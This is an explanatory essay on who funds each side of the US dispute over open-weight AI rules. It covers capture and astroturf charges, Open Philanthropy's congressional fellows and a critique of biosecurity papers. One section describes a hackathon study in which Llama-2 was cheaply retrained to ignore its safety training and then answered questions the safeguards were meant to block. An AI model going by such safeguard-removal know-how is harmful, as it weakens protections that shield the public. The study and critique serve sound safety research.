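# Follow the money in the open-weight AI dispute: charges of capture against AI safety philanthropy and of astroturf against industry

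## Who funds each side, and what capture and astroturf mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many people loosely call these models open source, though most of their developers don't release the training data. Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's own service. Since 2023 legislators, companies and campaigners, most of them in the United States, have argued over whether the law should restrict the release of powerful open-weight models, and over who funds each side. Supporters of open weights say that a few rich donors finance the campaign for AI safety rules. Safety advocates answer that companies and investors finance much of the opposition and hide behind front groups.

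### Why open weights divide people

A developer cannot take back open weights once it has published them, because other people hold copies on computers it does not control. It can no longer see who uses the model, cut off someone who abuses it or withdraw it after someone finds a dangerous flaw, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Safety advocates and supporters of release both base their arguments on this loss of control. A hospital or a small company can run an open-weight model on its own machines and adapt it to its needs, and no supplier can raise the price or shut it off.

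According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, the heads of the large AI companies took sides along this line in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, roughly matched the best closed systems. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta feared that a small group of gatekeepers would end up in control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them.

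Three kinds of rules are in dispute. A licensing rule would require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a model above a certain size or capability. A liability rule would make the developer pay for harm that other people do with its model. Opponents regard strict liability as an effective ban on open weights, because a publisher of open weights can't limit its liability by monitoring users the way a company running a closed service can. The third kind, testing before release, looks milder but matters more for open weights than for closed models, because the developer can't act on a bad result once the weights are published. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded testing body under federal oversight in July 2026, and Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing but not a blanket ban on open weights.

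### The funders

Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former reporter, has led their giving since 2011. Their private foundation, Good Ventures, holds the money, while a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, researches and recommends the grants, Observer reported in July 2026. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health, Forbes India reported, but Moskovitz is also the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The couple draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Many AI safety donors and staff come from that movement.

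Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money through a grant programme called the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also helped found two organisations that study threats to human survival, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* One of them, the Future of Life Institute, published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments.

The other side includes Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies, many of them AI companies. According to Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z's Megafund Model*, the firm's stakes in the coding tool Cursor and in OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, came to more than $8 billion in August 2026. Startups often build on models that others have published, so rules that made such models scarce would hurt the kind of companies a16z invests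 in.

Meta released its Llama models as open weights. It earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it loses little by giving a model away. Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, open or closed, so it gains when more people run models. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for publishing and downloading open-weight models. The Information described the purchase as an attempt to guide open-source AI as a counterweight to Anthropic.

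The two camps share some funders. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in the same round and was a nonvoting observer on the company's board. Anthropic sells closed models, and its market value was $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). So the two best-known donors to AI safety backed a company that could gain from rules against its open competitors. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that Moskovitz invested through Open Philanthropy, whereas Forbes India and the Los Angeles Times describe an investment by Moskovitz himself or by him and his wife.

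He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India. Their spokesman declined to tell the Times which nonprofit. Tallinn has not disclosed the size of his holding. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC, reported that he did not expect the investment to make money.

Supporters of open weights have also invested in closed laboratories. Andreessen Horowitz joined the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the $157 billion is in Singapore dollars). Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI, according to the company's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). On the other side, Tallinn has funded Zyphra, an open-source AI startup mentioned in KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors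 in Anthropic*.

Investors also do not always talk up what they own. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. This is close to a statement against interest, meaning a position that disadvantages the speaker or the speaker's funder. It would carry more weight if the couple had not already given up any personal profit from the shares. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

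### Capture, astroturf and conflict of interest

Regulatory capture occurs when firms or groups bend the rules that govern them away from the public interest and toward their own. The Chicago economist George Stigler made the idea famous with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

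Stigler starts from the fact that only the state may coerce. An industry with political influence gains more from control over who may enter the business, limits on substitutes (butter producers want margarine suppressed) or fixed prices than from cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His main example was the early 1930s, when American railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where railway hauls were long and trucks threatened the railways less. He also found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good, so the railways were not the only influence.

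A licence to release an AI model would be control over entry in Stigler's sense, and open-weight models are a substitute for closed services much as margarine was for butter. His theory therefore appeals to opponents of AI safety rules, but it is too sweeping to settle a case by itself. Fifty years after Stigler's article, a commentary in ProMarket listed the article's most famous line as the first of its weaknesses, calling it an overclaim. Stigler himself allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

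Moskovitz and Tuna run no AI company, so capture in the strict sense applies to them only through Anthropic. Some critics use the term more broadly, for a movement that gets its people and ideas into government. Stigler allowed for this use when he wrote of an "industry (or other group of like-minded people)" that uses the state for its purposes.

Astroturf is advocacy that looks spontaneous or independent but whose sponsor is hidden. The name comes from a brand of artificial grass and plays on "grassroots". Someone has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgement but have a personal stake in the result.

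An invented harbour town that is writing safety rules for its ferries can show the differences:

- **Capture:** The largest ferry company persuades the harbour board to require a hull that only its own boats have. The small operators close, and passengers are no safer than before.
- **Astroturf:** The company pays for a group named Families for Safe Crossings, which holds rallies and never mentions the company's money. This is astroturf even if the rule that the group wants is a good one.
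- **Conflict of interest:** The board's inspector owns shares in the company. She has the conflict before she has looked at a single boat, and she still has it if she goes on to judge every boat fairly.

Proof of a conflict of interest, capture or astroturfing is therefore not proof of the others. A tax filing that records a grant can establish a conflict of interest without showing that any rule changed as a result. A donor who publishes every grant is not running an astroturf campaign, however much they spend. US law also makes it easier for donors to stay anonymous when they give to some kinds of organization than to others. A super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend without limit, must name its donors, but a 501(c)(4), a type of advocacy nonprofit, need not, and journalists call its money dark money.

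### Bootleggers and Baptists

Capture theory has trouble explaining why sincere people so often campaign for rules that enrich somebody else. When the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected businesses to want the costly ones gone, but some feared he would get rid of them. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they shut down the legal competition for a day.

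Yandle explains in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason for a rule and then check that officials enforce it, while the bootleggers put up money and stay out of sight. He held that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own. Bootleggers, he wrote, care more about a rule's details than its principle, so they want a ban on Sunday sales but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. One of his examples is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal from the eastern states, because that coal no longer lost customers to cleaner coal from the West.

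The model does not require the two groups to meet or the Baptists to take the bootleggers' money, though Yandle's 1999 reading list includes a paper on the "optimal subsidization" of Baptists by bootleggers. The model also has no bearing on whether alcohol does harm.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, brought the "Baptists and bootleggers" model into the AI dispute in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) cast people who believe that AI threatens human survival as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money as a cartel of approved vendors, protected by regulation from startups and open source. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the big banks had won when the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 left them larger than before. He opposed any regulatory barriers to open source. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated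 the comparison a month later on a podcast that his firm sponsors.

Andreessen went further than Yandle. He wrote that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI, and he described AI safety experts as "paid to be doomers". Yandle's bootlegger, however, profits from the restriction itself, since it removes his competitors. A salaried researcher sells nothing that a licensing rule would protect. At most he gains from continued alarm, which is a conflict of interest but a common one, since industry pays its own researchers too. The writer Alan Jacobs replied, in marginal notes on a copy of the essay, that Andreessen himself gets paid more the more AI succeeds. Andreessen conceded that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer on their merits. He also allowed that the Baptists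 could be right and still serve as cover for bootleggers.

### The two charges

The strongest version of the capture charge against safety philanthropy is that a few donors with similar views fund the research that finds AI dangerous, the advocates who publicise it and the advisers who help officials write the rules. The charge does not accuse anyone of lying. On this account, legislators believe they are hearing many independent voices when the same donors fund them all. A closed laboratory can meet the resulting rules by setting up a compliance department, while an open developer would have to abandon its whole way of working. Some of the same donors backed a closed laboratory, so its success can give them more money to fund further warnings. Kevin Bass called this arrangement a "regulatory capture machine" in a September 2026 post on the social network X and wanted Congress to investigate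 it (Bass, 2026). He argued that it would continue whether or not the danger were real, because everyone involved has a reason to keep it going.

The charge of astroturf against industry starts from a plainer interest, which is profit. Companies and investors stand to make far more from AI than any foundation will ever give away, and rules on licensing, liability or testing would reduce those profits. Because voters distrust companies that lobby against safety rules, the companies are said to route money through nonprofits that need not name their donors, groups with patriotic or small-business names, and people online who appear to speak for themselves. A legislator then hears from worried startup founders and ordinary enthusiasts, and cannot tell which of them a large company has paid. In this version, the many sincere supporters of open source are the Baptists, and the firms that would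 profit from having no rules are the bootleggers. The charge depends on concealment, so a company that opposes a bill under its own name can be accused of self-interest, but it is not astroturfing.

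## Congressional fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the US Senate was working out how to regulate AI, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was hosting closed meetings with technology executives and researchers. On 13 October Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Such fellows are externally funded specialists who typically stay a year or two. Critics of AI safety philanthropy have relied on the article since, and a senator cited it when he opened an investigation the following summer.

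### Who the fellows were and who paid them

Open Philanthropy funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that it "effectively created" in 2022, in Bordelon's words. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for the first group. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon had started the fellowship as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, until Horizon could launch its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly.

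Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since then. Horizon's co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the institute now operated independently but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from autumn 2025, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon may well have made its own decisions by then, but Moskovitz and Tuna still provided a large part of its funding.

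Bordelon named six placements in Congress and asked each office about its fellow.

| Office | Role in AI policy | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Co-author of a licensing framework | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing; the senator makes his own decisions |
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | One of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI | The fellow always works under senior aides |
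| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican) | One of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young (Republican) | One of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI | The fellow works on biosecurity and has limited involvement in AI policy |
| House Science Committee | Helps to develop AI rules | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Helps to develop AI rules | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and now has a permanent job there |

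Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, at the think tank RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bordelon's critics worried most about the framework from Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, which would require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Schumer's group was still preparing its own legislation.

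Bordelon wrote that the legal basis for the salaries was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits that keep paying them. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows from working on issues related to their funder's interest if most of their pay comes from a single company, individual or industry. The House Ethics Committee tells members not to give fellows duties that would benefit the sponsoring organisation, even indirectly.

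It is unclear how the Senate rule applies to Horizon. Most of the money came from one married couple but passed through a foundation and a nonprofit before reaching anyone in Congress. The answer also depends on whether a donor's "interest" means only a financial stake or also a cause the donor cares about. Bordelon reported no ruling on either question.

### From salaries to licensing

The fellows' salaries, placements and previous jobs are well documented. Horizon disclosed on its website that Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Photographs from inside the Senate's September forum showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. Open Philanthropy wrote on its site that fellows would take part in "drafting legislation".

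The article also suggested that the fellows were steering Congress towards licensing and that licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic. Bordelon based this on critics' opinions and on the funder's ties to the two companies. He described no meeting, memo or draft in which a fellow argued for licences.

Open Philanthropy did have ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Anthropic's president was married to Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. Levine replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.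 Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. These answers deal with personal profit, but people can also favour a company because they help to run it or are married to someone who does.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had attended the September forum, told Bordelon that licensing could help the leading companies. She expected that only some companies would be able to meet the requirements, so that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". This is close to Stigler's point about control over entry. Lawyers and safety tests cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they are a heavier burden for the small one. Raji also feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

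Levine argued the opposite, writing that the burden of rules for the most powerful models would fall on companies with "vast resources" and give an advantage to startups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems the rules would not cover. Whether he was right depends on where legislators set the threshold. His argument holds for a startup that trains its own small models, but not for one that builds on another company's large open-weight model if that company cannot get a licence to release it.

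Altman had urged Congress to require licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Licensing was supposed to enrich Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

Bordelon did find one written licensing plan, but it came from Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher. In April 2023 Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed proposal to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Such a rule would affect open-weight models most. That month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI risk, and a larger grant for biosecurity followed in May. A RAND spokesperson said Alstott wanted the plan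 kept private because it was unfinished, and that the grants did not affect RAND's recommendations.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement regardless of the merits of licensing. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their backers could gain. "That is a conflict of interest," he told Bordelon. He overstated the case when he described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress", because a foundation was paying the fellows and Bordelon identified only one who came from an AI company. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy. The link was public, but a legislator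 who met a Horizon fellow would have had to look it up.

### What Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied

Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon had its own legal entity.

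Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. So there was no test of belief, but such an advertisement would naturally attract people who already worried about catastrophe. However, the Washington Examiner found that some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

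A year later, Muehlhauser gave a fuller defence of Open Philanthropy's AI grants in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, posted on a forum for effective altruists on 14 November 2024 under the username lukeprog (2024). He wrote that his AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies and mostly paid for training people and for basic research. Their grantees, he said, often disagreed and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. By his account, Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. He added that organisations it had directed money to regularly proposed policies that nearly all the leading AI companies seemed to oppose, as well as some that those companies supported.

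If that is right, it undermines the idea that Open Philanthropy gave money to protect Anthropic and OpenAI. It matters less to Stretton's complaint, which was about who should pay congressional staff. Muehlhauser also cited Horizon fellows as an example of work funded by Good Ventures that "engages with the right", meaning Republicans. He said this in a discussion of AI risk policy, so he evidently saw the fellows as useful to that cause, even though Horizon described itself as a neutral supplier of expertise.

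Another forum member, Habryka, doubted that critics fared as well as Muehlhauser suggested. He estimated that about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, and he believed that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, particularly for his own team.

### Fellows with industry money

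Levine and Zwetsloot had pointed out to Bordelon that other organisations also paid for congressional fellows. Seven weeks after his first article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported on six new AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 percent of the money. Horizon contributed $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds". Two of the six fellows went to Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows.

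The companies gave nearly the same defence as Open Philanthropy, saying they had no part in choosing or placing the fellows. Stretton repeated his objection and compared the arrangement to large banks paying the staff of the Banking Committee. Companies on both sides of the open-weight dispute paid for fellows. OpenAI and Nvidia helped fund the AAAS group, and a separate fellow in the office of Representative Bennie Thompson was "presented by" Facebook, which Meta owns.

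Congress had created the demand for fellows by closing its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and then tightening budgets for permanent staff. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Bordelon that "you get what you pay for." He saw another drawback in fellows usually leaving after a year or two, before an office can build lasting expertise.

### The story since 2023

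Others soon strengthened Bordelon's charge. He had written that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing AI bills. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that its fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". She offered no new evidence of what the fellows had done.

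In July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into outside funding of AI staff in the executive branch. His letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cited Bordelon's article for the concern that fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. It also cited a New York Post report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing government policy from the inside, although the Moskovitz money came from a foundation. The letter asked the agency for the names, duties and written agreements of its borrowed staff. It did not ask about fellows in Congress, where Cruz's committee had hosted one and then hired them.

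Cruz's second letter, sent to RAND in September 2024, had more evidence behind it. Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made in Senate testimony a few weeks before Biden signed it. RAND's spokesperson said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. This is better evidence of influence than anyone has produced about a Horizon fellow, because there is text to compare. RAND's advice probably mattered, and RAND had money from Open Philanthropy, but the evidence does not show that the money changed the advice. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is false, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever owned it.

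Neither letter contains a finding, and Cruz does not appear to have published one since, although he became the committee's chairman in 2025. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked for comment for its April article, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper had used the Freedom of Information Act to get records about Ben Buchanan, a CSET scholar who joined the Biden White House under the 1970 act and helped design the limits on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding at the time.

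The records support a weaker claim than the headline makes. Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export limits, but only in 2025, after Buchanan's work on them. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner itself cautioned that his ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

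Meanwhile, Horizon grew. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation by the charity recommender Founders Pledge, counted more than 50 placements and found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. By autumn 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows.

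Licensing did worse. Congress has not enacted it, so if the fellows were supposed to deliver it, they failed. Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and others had led key lawmakers to tone down their warnings. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on it.

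### What evidence would have shown influence

A fellow could have shaped a proposal that later failed, so a proposal's failure does not prove that the fellows never tried to influence it. The most direct proof of influence would be an editing history of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework showing that a fellow wrote the licensing clause or copied it from a paper such as Alstott's. Even then, Blumenthal might have asked for the clause, so an investigator would also need to know what he thought about licensing before the fellow arrived and whether Altman's public support for the idea had already persuaded him.

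Hawley put his name to the same framework, and Bordelon did not list a Horizon fellow in Hawley's office, so a senator could evidently reach that position without one. A proper test would compare many more offices to see whether those with fellows were more likely to support licensing than similar offices without them. It would also have to account for the possibility that senators already worried about AI were more willing to take a fellow.

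Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Horizon credited another fellow, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, with "supporting export controls" in its profile of her. This is evidence that she worked on a policy many effective altruists favour, but it does not show who gave her the task.

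According to POGO's *Congress still fails to enforce ethics rules for fellows*, Senate supervisors must file a report giving the amount and source of a fellow's outside pay, and fellows must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Those forms should exist and could show who paid the fellows, but they would not show who wrote what. The Freedom of Information Act, which produced the Buchanan records, does not cover Congress, so drafts and emails from the senators' offices will become public only if the offices or a former fellow releases them.

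## Open Philanthropy's grants and the papers on open models and biological weapons

Legislators and their advisers also rely on published research. In the autumn of 2023, a critic accused Open Philanthropy of paying for studies on biological weapons that could only find open models dangerous. Safety advocates feared that a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could guide an untrained person through making such a weapon, and that nobody could withdraw the model once its weights were public. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay posted in early November, a writer using the pseudonym 1a3orn reviewed the evidence for this fear, judged it very weak, and concluded that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the bad papers.

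### The trail of citations

1a3orn began with two conditions that evidence must meet to justify restricting open models. Under the substitution principle, it must show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a model from explaining gunpowder is pointless if people can read the explanation in an encyclopedia. Under the blocker principle, it must show that missing information is what holds attackers back. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so it makes more sense to control uranium than to censor physics textbooks.

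If knowledge made up only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that taught it perfectly would remove only 0.1 percent of the difficulty. 1a3orn cited a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University. The paper argued that developing a working weapon was a far greater obstacle than learning the basics of making one. 1a3orn could find no mention of it on the forums where people worried about the danger or on the institute's own website.

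Even evidence that met both conditions would not settle the policy, because open models also do good. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn argued that faster cures for several cancers could outweigh the harm of a hundred such attacks. Commenters rejected the comparison because they were worried about an engineered pandemic that could kill millions, and they doubted that a model could speed up cancer research without also helping an attacker.

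To judge the state of the evidence, 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in one policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The paper had 22 authors and came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and gave biological weapons as one of the reasons. 1a3orn chose it because people in AI policy had praised it, although a commenter noticed that the four people were its co-authors.

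Some of the citations were only background. Two described systems that used a language model to plan chemistry experiments. In one of them, human experts had built 17 specialised tools for the model, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed. The GovAI paper also cited OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4, in which the model reworked some compounds that were already public online. 1a3orn thought this suggested, if anything, that GPT-4 offered little beyond an internet connection.

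The best evidence in the paper came from Anthropic, which stood to gain if governments restricted open models. The company reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker compared with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small but might become serious within two to three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress much the same. 1a3orn counted this as "more than zero evidence" but objected that Anthropic had published its conclusion without the data, so outsiders could not check, for example, whether the experts had spent as long looking for the same information online.

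In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models could make existing knowledge accessible to more people and so lower the barriers to misuse. He ran no experiment; the only one in the trail of citations was a classroom exercise. According to 1a3orn, Sandbrink left open how much better than a search engine the models were and called the risks "still largely speculative". The GovAI paper cited him only for what highly capable models *could* do, which was fair, but the citation made a speculation look like a finding.

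### A classroom exercise and a hackathon

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a 2023 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which students without scientific training tried to find out whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. ("Dual-use" research can serve good or harmful ends.) Three groups of three or four students questioned GPT-4 and other chatbots, including some open models, for an hour. The chatbots suggested possible viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. The paper concluded that language models would put pandemic agents within reach of people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

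No group tried the same task with only a search engine, and the paper did not discuss how much of the information was easy to find online. 1a3orn reported finding most of the alarming material with a handful of searches. Students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so it is uncertain how much of what the groups learned came from the chatbots.

Soice and colleagues were open about some of this. Their methods section calls the work a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert reliably through the whole process. They wanted outside experts to test large new models before the public got access, developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and suppliers to screen all orders for synthetic DNA. They did not ask for a ban on open weights.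 A developer of open models could remove those papers as easily as any other developer, and the protection would survive release because the model would never have learned what was in them.

Other people then relied on the exercise for more than it could support. The GovAI paper cited it twice, Sandbrink cited it once, and a statement from a biosecurity meeting convened by the think tank Helena also cited it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited it for the claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. Someone who read all four documents might count four sources for the danger without noticing that they all cited the same one-hour classroom exercise.

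While 1a3orn was writing, an overlapping team from MIT and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger et al., 2023), a study of a hackathon with 17 participants. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in biology. The team gave each of them two versions of Llama-2-70B, then the largest open-weight language model. One was Meta's chat version, with its safety training. Developers had trained the other, which the team called Spicy, to ignore that safety training.

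The participants played terrorists who stated their intentions openly, and they spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers wanted openly malicious requests because even Llama-2 would usually refuse them, so its refusals could stand in for those of a future model with much better safeguards.

Meta's version almost always refused to help, while Spicy nearly always tried. None of the participants obtained everything they would have needed, though one came very close, and all but one said Spicy was much more helpful. When the researchers asked Spicy about what participants had missed, it could answer. But the researchers already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, which a beginner could not.

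Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. They estimated that training Llama-2-70B had cost $3 million to $6 million and that stripping out its safeguards had cost $200. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to protect them from theft, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold, whoever caused it, and should have to insure against it. They based the proposal on nuclear power law, which makes plant owners pay for damage regardless of fault.

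The hackathon compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them. This is reasonable evidence that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from open weights and that the stripped model will then answer questions the safeguards were meant to block. The study doesn't show that those answers help an attacker more than a search engine would, because no participant had only a search engine.

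The paper anticipated this objection. It argued that models make information easier to understand and plans easier to assess, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks feasible. It did not claim that models provide otherwise unattainable information. 1a3orn answered by imagining a world in which nobody had invented good internet search until 2020. Researchers in that world, 1a3orn argued, could have published the same passage with "Google search" in place of the language models, and few readers would have thought it a good reason to outlaw search engines.

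The team had given Spicy extra training on published virology papers, and critics said this made the model a convenient index to papers anyone could read. In a revision of the paper uploaded on 1 November, the team wrote that the extra training had not appreciably improved the model. 1a3orn objected that the team reported no comparison to support this, and added that if the team was right, a developer could safely release a model trained without such papers.

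### The common funder

Having found the evidence weak, 1a3orn looked up who had paid for it and listed the following grants from Open Philanthropy.

| Recipient | Place in the trail | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the classroom exercise | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Think tank apparently behind the biosecurity statement | About $500,000 |
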